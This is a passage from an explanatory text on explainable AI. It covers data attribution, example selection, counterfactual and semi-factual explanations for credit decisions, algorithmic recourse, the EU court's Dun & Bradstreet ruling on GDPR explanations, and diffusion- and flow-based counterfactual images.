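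Removing the supporting sentences also reduced the Wikipedia model's accuracy surprisingly little, from 20.5% to 17.3% on facts with enough support in the data. A model can apparently pick the right answer from related facts or from how common each answer is. In such cases, there may be no short list of responsible sentences for an attribution method to find.

Tracing a harmful behaviour can be equally indirect. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) discuss an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues looked for the sources of toxic language in a small model. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and odd words in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues separated these and penalized only about 2%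 of tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. Matlin and colleagues caution that even a successful intervention doesn't prove the explanation that motivated it.

### Choosing which examples to show

An influence method ranks thousands or millions of training examples, but a person can read perhaps ten. Most systems show the highest-ranked examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) argue in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* that this is a poor choice, because these often include outliers that influence nearly every prediction and several versions of the same example.

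They score a selection as a whole by how well it can reconstruct the query's gradient. The reconstruction is a weighted average of the selected examples' gradients, with no negative weights. The score, in decibels, is

selection relevance = 10 × log₁₀(squared length of the query's gradient ÷ squared length of the error).

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing a gradient of zero. Suppose the query's gradient is (2, 1). Two examples with gradients (2, 0) and (2, 2) reconstruct it perfectly, since their average is (2, 1). Two copies of (2, 0) leave an error of (0, 1) and score about 7. A single outlier at (20, 0) points in nearly the right direction but scores about −18 because it is far too large.

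Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters (Olmo 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5) on Tülu 3, a collection of instructions and responses. They explained 1,000 test cases using 86,600 of the training examples. They ranked these examples by influence using DataInf, which approximates influence functions, and LESS, which compares gradients, with BM25 as a baseline. The table gives the average scores for ten examples.

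| Selection | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential | −22.9 | −22.3 | 22.2 |
| Most influential, adjusted for coverage | −20.3 | −20.2 | 30.0 |
| Random | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Least influential | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

With both influence methods, the top ten examples did far worse than ten random ones. Choosing the most helpful or most harmful examples was hardly better. The least influential examples did better than random ones, and Schoenegger and Roth's explanation is that these examples are the least likely to push the model away from its prediction. But their score of −0.1 is about what a gradient of zero would get, so they explain almost nothing either.

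The adjusted selection in the second row is their remedy. It treats the choice as a facility location problem, like placing a few warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. From the 100 most influential examples, an algorithm repeatedly picks the one with the highest value of

(added coverage + 1)^λ ÷ cost^(1 − λ).

Coverage is high if every candidate resembles at least one selected example, and cost is low for influential examples. Setting λ to 0 selects the ten most influential examples, and setting it to 1 ignores influence within the 100 candidates. The table uses λ = 0.5, which removed near-duplicates and improved all three methods, but DataInf and LESS still scored far below random choice.

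The score may not measure what a good explanation needs. As a check, Schoenegger and Roth tested whether training each model for one more step on the selected examples made its original response more likely than a step on random examples did. Across all selections, the result had almost no correlation with the score (0.09). Among selections that scored above 0, the correlation was 0.58, but this depended on BM25, and for DataInf and LESS it was negative in all three models. The experiment also involved no users, and Schoenegger and Roth say it can't show whether inaccurate influence estimates caused the low scores.

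Even if the influence estimates were perfect, choosing which examples to show would still be a problem. Outliers help a developer find wrong labels but are of little use to the refused applicant. The ten most influential records for the applicant's prediction might all be versions of one unusual default. The applicant would then learn about a single past borrower, but not what connects that borrower's record to their own income or debt.

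## Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the applicant's own figures, rather than another borrower's, that would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the idea its standard form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They compare the real case with an imagined one in which some features change, the rest stay the same, and the model returns a different result. Ideally, the imagined case is as close to the real one as these conditions allow.

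### The objective

Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's parameters. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues hold the parameters fixed and adjust the input. They look for the input x′ with the lowest value of

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

- x is the query, and x′ is the candidate counterfactual.
- f(x′) is the model's output for the candidate, and y′ is the output the person wants. The squared difference is zero if the candidate gets exactly that output.
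- d(x, x′) is the distance between the query and the candidate.
- λ sets how heavily a wrong output counts compared with distance.

The full objective also takes the maximum over λ, which makes even a small difference between the model's output and the target y′ unacceptable. In practice, a computer solves the problem for one value of λ, then raises λ and solves it again until the output is close enough to y′.

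The refused applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 10 and a score of −1, and needs a score of 0. Let the distance be the sum of the absolute changes in income and debt, in thousands of pounds. At λ = 1, the best candidate is the query itself, because any improvement in the score costs too much distance. Larger values make it worth reducing the debt:

| λ | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
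| 1 | 30 | 10 | −1 |
| 5 | 30 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| 25 | 30 | 5.5 | −0.1 |
| 250 | 30 | 5.05 | −0.01 |

The debt approaches the exact answer, 5. The search approaches the decision boundary from the refusal side, so a bank would need to set y′ slightly above 0 to be sure of an approval.

### The distance measure decides the advice

The bank's formula is the same in every row of the next table, but the nearest approved point differs.

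| Distance measure | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, in thousands | 32 | 6 |
| Sum of absolute changes, in thousands | 30 | 5 |
| Sum of absolute changes, with income in units of 10 and debt in units of 2.5 | 40 | 10 |
| Straight line, in the same larger units | 38 | 9 |

Debt counts double in the formula, so reducing it requires the smallest change when a thousand pounds of either feature counts as the same distance. In the larger units, one unit of income adds 1 to the score, while paying off one unit of debt adds only 0.5, so raising income requires a smaller change.

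Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each feature's absolute change by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results. The MAD is the median distance of the data from their median, so a change counts for less if the feature varies widely among people. Adding up absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, whereas straight-line distance spreads the change across all of them. If the MAD among the bank's past applicants were 10 for income and 2.5 for debt, this measure would give the third row of the table, an income of 40.

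Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell tested several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. The network predicted below-average grades for one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. Using straight-line distance in raw units, the student would have needed a grade average of 8.4, about twice the usual maximum, to get an average prediction. Adjusting for the spread of each feature gave a grade average of 2.9 and an LSAT score of 34.1. The measure based on median absolute deviation (MAD) changed only the LSAT score, to 34.9.

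The MAD measures how much people differ from one another, not how hard it is for one person to change. Incomes may vary widely among applicants even though few of them could get a large raise. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) identifies a common assumption that the training data alone can put different features on the same scale. To give useful advice, a bank needs information about effort from another source, such as the applicants.

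### Requirements that conflict

Researchers usually want a counterfactual to have several properties:

- Validity: the model gives it the desired result.
- Closeness: it is near the query.
- Sparsity: it changes few features.
- Realism: it resembles real data.
- Diversity: if a person receives several counterfactuals, they offer different options.
- Actionability: the person could make the change, which rules out becoming younger.

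Closeness and sparsity conflict in the loan example. The point with an income of 32 and a debt of 6 is about 4.5 away from the applicant in straight-line distance, but it differs in both features. Reducing the debt to 5 changes only one feature, but the resulting point is 5 away.

*RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) measured such conflicts in a benchmark of 27 methods. The table gives results for four of these methods on a linear model of credit risk with 20 input features, using at most 50 people with unfavourable predictions. Distance from real data is the average distance to the five nearest training cases, so a lower value means a more realistic counterfactual.

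| Method | Success rate | Features changed | Distance from query | Distance from real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2017 method | 100% | 7.7 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| CoGS | 100% | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CFVAE | 100% | 12.8 | 2.14 | 0.03 |
| FACE | 86% | 5.9 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The original method stayed closest to the query but changed nearly eight features on average. CoGS changed only one, but its examples were more than twice as far from the query. CFVAE, which generates examples with an autoencoder, produced the most realistic ones, but they were about 16 times as far from the query as the original method's. No method can be best on every measure, so choosing one requires deciding which properties matter most for the people who will receive the explanations.

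### Real cases and constructed points

FACE works from existing cases instead of constructing a point freely. The simplest version of this approach picks the nearest past case with a different outcome. For the refused applicant, that might be the colleague with an income of 30 and a debt of 4. The colleague's figures are realistic, but matching them would mean paying off 6 thousand when 5 would be enough, and in a small dataset the gap could be much larger. Some methods therefore start with a real case and look for a point between it and the query. On the line between the colleague and the applicant, the model's answer changes at a debt of 5.

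Constructed points can be closer to the original input, but the basic objective doesn't keep them realistic. In the law school experiment, race was coded as 0 for white students and 1 for Black students, yet the first search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once for each permitted value and keeping the closer result. The problem is harder for images, where the same kind of search often produces adversarial examples, with changes too small for a person to notice.

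Showing a real case may also reveal someone's private data. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) lists this as a risk of example-based explanations. A constructed point avoids this risk but could expose the model instead. In the bank's case, any two points on the decision boundary are enough to draw the whole line between approval and refusal. Models with more features need more points, but the paper also reports that attackers have used explanations to copy models.

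### Semi-factuals

A semi-factual is an input that differs clearly from the query but gets the same prediction. For example, the bank would still refuse the applicant if their income were 38 and their debt stayed at 10, because the score would be −0.2. A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, whereas a semi-factual is most informative when the change is large.

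Semi-factuals can save people wasted effort. An applicant who expects a raise of 8 thousand would learn that the raise alone isn't enough. Semi-factuals can also show how secure a favourable result is. The past applicant with an income of 36 and a debt of 7 would still have got the loan with an income of 34. But a semi-factual doesn't show that a feature is unimportant. Income still affects the bank's decision, because adding 2 thousand to the 38 would reverse it.

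### A fact, a piece of advice and a causal claim

People can read "an income of 40 would have been enough" in at least three ways:

- With an income of 40 and a debt of 10, the model gives a score of 0. This is a fact about the model.
- If the applicant finds a way to earn 40, the bank will approve the loan. This is advice.
- If the applicant earned 40, they would be more likely to repay. This is a causal claim about the world.

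Wachter and colleagues claim only that a counterfactual is true of the model, and they point out that a model's dependence on a feature need not reflect reality. For example, a model could rate people born under Capricorn as more trustworthy. A counterfactual about an applicant's birthday would then be true of the model, although star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

Whether the advice works also depends on what else changes when the applicant acts. Suppose the better-paid job requires a car, which the applicant buys with a loan of 3 thousand. Their income rises to 40 and their debt to 13, so the score is −0.6 and the bank refuses again. The counterfactual was correct, but it assumed the debt would stay at 10.

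Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show that dependent features can also make the advice too demanding. "Recourse" means a way to get an unfavourable decision reversed. In their example, a lender approves a loan if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000.

The applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, which gives a total of $200,000. If savings stay the same, the salary has to rise to $100,000. But suppose that people save 30% of their salary, plus or minus a personal amount. The effect of a raise then takes three steps to calculate:

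1. Work out the personal amount from the current figures: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = $2,500.
2. Set the salary to its new value, say $85,000.
3. Recalculate the savings: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

The total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, so a $10,000 raise is enough, rather than $25,000. Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the least-effort action whose full consequences change the decision, instead of the nearest point. They prove that acting only on the features that differ in a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce that counterfactual if and only if those features don't affect any others.

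Finding out how the features affect one another is difficult. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also describes a method that uses only a diagram of which features affect which to give advice with a high probability of success. Wachter and colleagues argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and that people don't need one to check their records. If the bank recorded a debt of 10 instead of 5, correcting the error won't change the applicant's income. This is a good reason to use counterfactuals to find mistakes, but it doesn't make them reliable as advice.

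A claim that an action will improve the real outcome needs evidence about that outcome, not just about the model's prediction. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses a model to choose software engineers for interviews. The model favours applicants with a master's degree and those who often publish code on GitHub. Studying for the degree makes people better engineers. Frequent GitHub activity is a result of being a keen engineer, and an applicant can fake it with a tool that posts changes automatically. Faking it would raise the model's score without improving the applicant's skills, yet a method that looks for the easiest way to change the prediction may well recommend it.

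### Many equally good answers

The refused applicant can reach the decision boundary in infinitely many ways, and sometimes several of them are the same distance away. If income is measured in units of 2 thousand and debt in units of 1 thousand, raising income to 40 and reducing debt to 5 are both changes of 5 units, and so is doing half of each.

Whoever chooses which counterfactual to present has power over what the recipient learns. A bank could mention the option that suits its business, or leave out one that would embarrass it. In the law school experiment, the counterfactuals for the two Black students included a change of race to white, which showed that race affected the network's predictions for them. Those for the three white students didn't mention race, even though the same network made the predictions. Wachter and colleagues warn that although a counterfactual can show that a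 decision depended on race, one that omits race doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

Some researchers recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, so that someone who can't earn more can see how much debt to pay off instead. But more varied counterfactuals tend to be further from the query, the person's original data. Ahmed and colleagues used four methods to generate up to five counterfactuals per person for a neural network trained on German credit data. The three methods with the most varied sets produced counterfactuals that were on average 0.8 to 1.1 from the query and 0.9 to 1.1 from one another. Those from the fourth method were on average about 0.2 from the query and 0.3 from one another. A long list would also be hard to use, so it may be better to ask people what they can change before searching for counterfactuals.

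### When the model changes

The applicant may need a year to earn more or pay off debt, and the bank may have retrained its model by then. Retraining is especially likely to invalidate the nearest counterfactual because it lies on the decision boundary. If the constant in the bank's formula changed from −2 to −2.1, every point that had scored 0 would score −0.1. An applicant who had raised their income to 40 as advised would be refused again, while one who had reached 42 would be approved.

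Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, measures how much harder it is to satisfy several equally plausible models at once. The test used 24 linear models of similar accuracy, trained on German credit data, and people whom at least half of them rejected. Each person could move up to 2 units, where one unit is a standard deviation in a single feature. Within this budget:

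- On average, a single model would approve 92.5% of people after a suitable change.
- For 64.4%, every model had some change that would satisfy it, though not necessarily the same one.
- For 57.2%, one change would satisfy all 24 models.

Jabbari's algorithm looks for a change of the last kind. It first gives every model equal weight and finds the change with the best weighted result. It then gives more weight to the models for which that change gives the worst results and searches again, usually for 200 rounds. It found a common change for 57.1% of people, almost as many as possible. With a budget of 5, it succeeded for 99.7%. Allowing larger changes therefore solved most of the problem on these data, but not everyone can make them.

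Advice that satisfies a known list of models may still fail on others. On one large credit dataset, the algorithm's advice satisfied all 24 linear models for everyone tested, but when Jabbari drew 50 new models of similar accuracy, it satisfied all of them for no one. On the German data, the success rate fell only from 100% to 99%. For neural networks, the smallest changes that satisfied 12 networks also satisfied all 50 new ones at most 2% of the time. Requiring all 50 to accept is a very strict test, because a real applicant faces only one new model. If each model independently accepted a person with 95% probability, all 50 would accept that person only about 8% of the time.

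Ahmed and colleagues ran a test closer to an applicant's situation. They generated counterfactuals for a neural network trained on one German credit dataset, then checked them on a network trained on another, which stood in for later data. All seven methods they tested were designed to withstand such changes. LARR's advice worked for everyone on both networks, but the other six methods had success rates of 34% to 76% on the second. LARR also found no valid counterfactuals for a neural network trained on COMPAS data. Robust advice can also be impractical. ROAR, another of the seven, changed all 20 features in the credit test.

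The advice can cause the model to change. If thousands of applicants fake their GitHub activity, it will no longer indicate skill, and a retrained model will stop relying on it. Applicants who followed the advice would then fail, even though it worked when they received it. König and colleagues identify two ways this can happen. The advice can change a feature that is an effect of the outcome, or such a feature can influence which advice people get. They recommend advising applicants to change only the causes of the outcome, in ways that are likely to make them qualified. In their experiments, this kind of advice stayed valid in a wide range of settings, while ordinary counterfactuals often didn't. But giving such advice requires the causal knowledge that Wachter and colleagues wanted to avoid needing.

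A lender could also solve much of the problem without better algorithms by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period. The lender, rather than the applicant, would then bear the risk of the model being retrained, and it would have a reason not to recommend changes that are easy to fake.

### Counterfactuals in European law

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly to get around a legal dispute. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mentions explanations of automated decisions only in Recital 71, which is part of its non-binding introduction. Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the regulation contained no binding right to have individual decisions explained. It did require "meaningful information about the logic involved", but they took this to mean a general overview of the system. They argued that organizations should offer counterfactuals anyway, because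 these would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and organizations wouldn't have to disclose how their models work.

The EU Court of Justice took a broader view of the law in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to tell her.

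In February 2025, the Court held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how such a system works and of the result it produced about them. The organization has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Providing a complicated formula or listing every step of the calculation isn't enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

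The Court also said that the Austrian court "could" find a counterfactual explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible, one telling the woman how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that such information "could in particular be appropriate". The Court therefore allowed counterfactuals but didn't require them, and it didn't say that a single one would always be enough. A refused applicant who is told only that "an income of 40 would have been enough" doesn't learn that the bank also used their debt, so a fuller answer would probably have to cover both features.

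Trade secrets don't give organizations a general exemption. If a firm believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The judgment overturns the view that the GDPR contains no binding right to an explanation, and supports the proposal that counterfactuals can help provide one.

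## Counterfactuals made by generative models

A counterfactual for the refused loan applicant changes numbers the applicant understands, such as income and debt. Each number in a photograph gives only the brightness of one pixel, so a counterfactual for an image classifier has to show a change that people can recognize, such as adding glasses to a face. Most researchers now produce these images with generative models, which make the images more realistic but add a second opaque model to the explanation.

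### Why the loan method produces noise

Wachter and colleagues' method looks for the closest input that gets the desired result. In a table with two features, the change usually has to be large enough to notice. In an image, a tiny change to every pixel can be enough. Suppose that a classifier adds up the brightness of 10,000 pixels, each between 0 and 1, using weights of 0.01 and −0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.02 in the direction that helps raises the score by

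10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2,

although most people wouldn't see the difference. Drawing glasses on a face might change 500 pixels by 0.5 each. In straight-line distance, the image with glasses is about 11 from the original, while the one with faint noise is only 2 away. If both get the new prediction, the search returns the noise.

The result is an adversarial example. The classifier labels it differently from the original, but a person who compares the two learns nothing about which objects or shapes matter.

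### Counterfactual, adversarial and affirmative examples

Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples by how probable they are. In their definition, an input x′ is a counterfactual for the query x if it meets three conditions:

- Closeness: d(x, x′) ≤ δ, where d is a measure of distance.
- Validity: the classifier gives the target class a higher probability than any other class.
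- Realism: p(x′) ≥ ε, where p is the distribution of real data. Vaeth and colleagues call this fidelity.

An adversarial example meets the same conditions for closeness and validity, but p(x′) ≤ ε.

Suppose real cases have two features, a and b, and b is always the square of a. A classifier answers "yes" if a + b is at least 6, and the query is (1, 1). The nearest point that gets a "yes" is (3, 3), about 2.8 away, but no real case has these values because b would be 9 when a is 3. The nearest realistic point that gets a "yes" is (2, 4), about 3.2 away. If δ is 3.5, then (3, 3) is an adversarial example and (2, 4) is a counterfactual.

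Vaeth and colleagues also define an affirmative example, which is a counterfactual to the counterfactual. It is realistic and close to the counterfactual, but the classifier gives it the original class. Here, (1.9, 3.61) would be an affirmative example because its features add up to 5.51. For a face, the counterfactual might add glasses and the affirmative example might remove them. Seeing the prediction change both times gives the user more evidence that the glasses affect it.

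Poché and colleagues instead define an adversarial example as an input that makes the classifier wrong. They add that adversarial examples differ from counterfactuals only in their goal, which is usually to test a model's robustness rather than to explain it.

The two criteria can disagree. Suppose a hair-colour classifier relies on gender, and its output changes to "blond" when a generator turns a dark-haired man into a dark-haired woman. The picture is realistic, so Vaeth and colleagues would count it as a counterfactual if it is close enough to the original. The rival criterion would make it an adversarial example because the output is wrong. Yet the picture shows that the classifier relies on gender, which a developer needs to know. The rival criterion also requires a correct answer, and many decisions don't have one, such as how much risk a bank should accept. It makes more sense in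 security research, where the wrong answer causes the harm.

Realism is therefore the better criterion for explanation, but it is hard to apply because the result depends on the chosen values of δ and ε, and nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. The definition also doesn't require the change to be visible, so an imperceptible change could meet all three conditions if the query is already very close to the decision boundary.

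### Searching a generator's latent space

One way to keep a counterfactual realistic is to search among the images that a generative model can produce. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, use a generator G, which turns a short list of numbers z into an image, and an encoder, which does the reverse. The method has four steps:

1. Train the generator and encoder on data like the classifier's.
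2. Encode the query to get a starting value of z.
3. Change z gradually to reduce L(x, G(z)) + λ × ℓ(f(G(z)), y′).
4. Stop when the classifier's answer switches to the target, and show the image G(z).

L measures how far the new image is from the query, and ℓ measures how far the classifier f is from giving the target class y′. The objective resembles Wachter and colleagues', but the search can change only z. In the example with two features, the generator would be G(z) = (z, z²). Changing z from 1 to 2 moves the output from (1, 1) to (2, 4), but no value of z produces (3, 3).

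Joshi and colleagues used the method to compare two classifiers that distinguish black from blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained the first on all the faces with black or blond hair, and the second on only black-haired men and blond women, so that the second could rely on gender. A separate classifier then checked whether the person's apparent gender changed along with the hair. This happened in 17% of cases for the first classifier and 43% for the second. Among blond women, it happened in 5% of cases for the first and 50% for the second.

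StylEx, which Google researchers introduced in 2021, includes the classifier in the generator's training. It trains a generative adversarial network whose "style" coordinates control different aspects of a picture, and penalizes the network if a rebuilt image gets a different prediction from the original. It then changes the coordinates one at a time and keeps those that affect the classifier most. For a classifier of cats and dogs, one coordinate might open the animal's mouth and another might change the shape of its pupils. Showing these changes separately makes it easier to see which one matters than combining them in a single image.

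### Guiding a diffusion model

Diffusion models have largely replaced these generators because they produce better images and are easier to train. The usual method adds noise to part of the way and then removes it:

1. Mix the query with random noise, x_t = √α × x + √(1 − α) × noise. With α = 0.25, this keeps half of the original signal and adds 0.87 times the noise, which hides details but leaves the rough layout.
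2. Use the diffusion model to remove a little of the noise.
3. Nudge the image in the direction that raises the classifier's score for the target class.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the image is clean.

An ordinary classifier is not trained on noisy images, so its gradients for them are unreliable. DiME therefore estimates the finished image at every step and gives that estimate to the classifier, but this takes about 1,800 denoising steps per counterfactual. FastDiME makes each estimate in a single step and is roughly 20 times faster. DVCE adds a robust classifier, one trained to resist adversarial changes, and adjusts the guidance when the two classifiers disagree. ACE first makes an adversarial example, then uses the diffusion model to turn the adversarial noise into a realistic change.

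Vaeth and colleagues start from pure noise instead, so that the layout of the query doesn't limit the search. They state the task as the generative explainer problem:

maximize λ × p(target class | x′) − d(x, x′), with x′ drawn from the generative model.

The first term rewards validity, the second rewards closeness, and drawing x′ from the generative model is meant to keep it realistic. Vaeth and colleagues' algorithm, XAIDIFF, predicts the finished image at each denoising step and uses the gradient of both terms to adjust the next step. These adjustments can still move the image away from the realistic images the model would produce unaided, and Vaeth and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mathematical guarantees.

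### Testing the definitions

To test XAIDIFF, Vaeth and colleagues created SportBalls, a dataset of artificial images that each show three balls, drawn from up to five kinds, on a white background. The balls vary in size and position and can overlap. Their classifier detected soccer balls with 96.8% accuracy, and they explained its predictions for four images. They also explained predictions for four CelebA faces without glasses. They produced counterfactuals, adversarial examples made by changing pixels directly, and images from two incomplete versions of XAIDIFF, one without the closeness term and one without the classifier's guidance.

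The table gives averages. Improbable images take more bits to encode, so the last column measures realism as the extra bits per pixel value that the diffusion model would need for the image, compared with the original.

| Dataset | Images | Distance from original | Confidence in target class | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SportBalls | Counterfactual | 0.7 | 100% | +0.3 |
| SportBalls | Adversarial | 0.0 | 83.4% | +0.4 |
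| SportBalls | Without closeness | 1.2 | 100% | +0.6 |
| SportBalls | Without guidance | 0.1 | 51.5% | 0.0 |
| CelebA | Counterfactual | 0.6 | 99.5% | −0.4 |
| CelebA | Adversarial | 0.1 | 86.5% | +1.1 |
| CelebA | Without closeness | 4.7 | 99.3% | +0.2 |
| CelebA | Without guidance | 0.6 | 49.9% | −0.5 |

In the counterfactuals, the soccer balls were gone and the faces wore glasses, while the adversarial changes were invisible. Affirmatives for the faces removed the glasses and were closer to the counterfactuals (0.2) than to the original photographs (0.6).

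The realism scores fit the definitions for CelebA but not for SportBalls. By definition, realism is the only property that distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples. On SportBalls, the scores of the two differed by 0.1 bits, while the standard deviation among the counterfactuals was 0.4. Images made without the closeness term scored as less realistic than the adversarial ones. The measure may therefore be too imprecise to classify individual images, even when a person can easily see the difference.

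Vaeth and colleagues didn't test whether the images helped anyone understand the classifier. They also couldn't compare XAIDIFF with earlier diffusion methods, because they had trouble reproducing the published results.

### Newer generators

Recent methods are faster, produce larger images or give users more control. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching, which learns a direct route between images. It pairs each training image with a similar one from another class, and a network learns which way to move at each point on a straight line between them, with an extra reward if the classifier gives the target class. To explain a new image, CounterFlow follows the learned directions for 40 small steps. On CIFAR-10 it reached the target class every time, compared with 16% for FastDiME, which needed about 900 times as much computation. The images were at most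 32 pixels wide, and Sevellec and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) presents C-VCE, a method that builds a concept bottleneck into the diffusion model so that a user can switch on a concept such as "smiling". C-VCE got the desired result for 97.9% of CelebA faces, compared with 99.8% for a version of DVCE. On average, C-VCE changed the pixels 31% less, and it produced fewer faces that a face detector failed to recognize.

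*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) uses existing generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3, instead of training one for each dataset. This allows counterfactuals of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. At that size, eye colour changed along with hair colour, because blue eyes and blond hair often occur together in the data. FastDiME's lower-resolution images did not show this change.

*Back to the Feature* (Wang, Che et al., 2025) extends the approach to video. Its method, BTTF, uses a model that generates a video from a first frame and random noise. BTTF first looks for noise that reproduces the original video, then adjusts that noise until the classifier gives the target class. The person in the new video starts in the same position but might wave differently or take a selfie instead. Generating a four-second counterfactual takes about two hours on a high-end graphics processor.

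### What comes from the generator?

All of these methods explain one black box with another, as Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. A change in the image might reflect what the classifier relies on, what the generator has learned about normal images, or an artifact of the search. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) likewise warns of counterfactuals that don't match the classifier's decision logic. Poché and colleagues leave generated examples out of their survey partly for this reason and partly because generated images may be unrealistic, though the second reason is less convincing now than it was in 2023.

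A generator can change an image more than is needed to switch the classifier's prediction. In most of the examples that Sevellec and colleagues show, the classifier switches to the target class early on the route from the first image to the last, and the remaining steps make the new image more convincing. When they removed the reward for reaching the target class, 68.9% of the images still reached it. The classifier still had some influence, since they used its predictions to sort the training images, but the generator had mostly learned to turn one class into another without further guidance.

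Sevellec and colleagues also replaced the classifier with a deliberately impaired copy, which lowered its accuracy from 94.8% to 86.3%. CounterFlow still reached the target class every time, and its realism scores hardly changed. They present this as a strength, because the method doesn't require an accurate classifier. But it also means that we can't tell from good scores whether the images reveal what a particular classifier uses.

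A generator can also hide changes that would affect the classifier. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, the version of DVCE they tested succeeded in 74.8% of cases and C-VCE in 1.3%. Bearded women are very rare in CelebA, so C-VCE left the faces almost unchanged. This may be reasonable for editing photographs, but it is a serious flaw in an explanation, because the user would never find out if the classifier reacted strangely to a bearded woman.

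When a counterfactual image changes a feature it wasn't meant to change, it can be hard to tell whether the generator or the classifier is responsible. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment, 45.5% of the black-haired men appeared to become women as their hair became blond, even when the classifier was trained on all the faces. The classifier may have learned to associate blond hair with women, or the generator may have had too few examples of blond men to produce one. The results can't distinguish between these explanations.

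Wang and colleagues extend the objection to other sources of guidance. If DVCE relies on a robust classifier, its images may reflect the features that classifier uses. Another method, UVCE, puts the name of the target class in the text prompt, so the generator's learned associations with that word can shape the result. BTTF uses the same neutral prompt for every video in a dataset, such as "This is a synthetic video", and is guided only by the classifier being examined. This removes both influences, but the video generator still determines which movements are possible.

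Generated counterfactuals still have some value despite these problems, because anyone can run the classifier on the finished image to confirm its new prediction. It is uncertain which of the visible changes caused that prediction. If a counterfactual adds both glasses and a smile, a developer can restore the original mouth and run the classifier again to test the glasses alone. It is harder to discover a change that the generator never produced.

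### Doing without a generator

Using only real images avoids the objection, but the nearest one with a different prediction usually differs from the query image in many ways. Kelly and colleagues instead alter the query image without training another model.

Their method looks for a small change that would make a classifier see disease in a medical image it has labelled healthy. For brain scans, it works as follows:

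1. For each training scan that the classifier labels "tumour", cover different parts of the image and observe the effect. This identifies a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the label.
2. For a scan that the classifier labels healthy, find the most similar tumour scan.
3. Choose a small rectangle in the healthy scan and move its pixels gradually towards brightness values from the tumour scan's set.
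4. If the label doesn't change, try a larger rectangle. Once it does, smooth the edges.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that the classifiers had labelled negative. The better of two versions changed the prediction for 85% of the brain scans within a distance of 0.25 on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference. It succeeded for 67% of the skin images within a distance of 0.48. A diffusion model and a generative adversarial network made much larger changes, and some of the diffusion model's images showed a completely different sample. The adversarial network's images also resembled one another more than the originals did, which suggests it had learned one standard way to change the prediction.

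This is a good answer to the objection that the explanation comes from a second model, but the method gives up realism. A grey patch that changes "healthy" to "tumour" needn't look like a tumour, so Vaeth and colleagues might call it an adversarial example. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier, and a doctor would want to know if a meaningless patch could produce a diagnosis. The result still depends on factors such as the shape of the patch and the available tumour scans. It also isn't clear how much more a doctor would learn from such a patch than from an ordinary adversarial example, which Kelly and colleagues didn't include in their comparison. They have yet to test whether clinicians find the images useful.

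### Scores that reward noise

Closeness is a poor measure of a counterfactual image's quality, because adversarial noise nearly always wins. Wang and colleagues compared BTTF with a standard adversarial attack on a classifier of facial emotions:

| Measure | Adversarial attack | BTTF |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions changed | 100% | 99% |
| Structural similarity to the original (higher is better) | 0.99 | 0.81 |
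| Perceptual difference (lower is better) | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Difference in image statistics (lower is better) | 0.68 | 19.03 |
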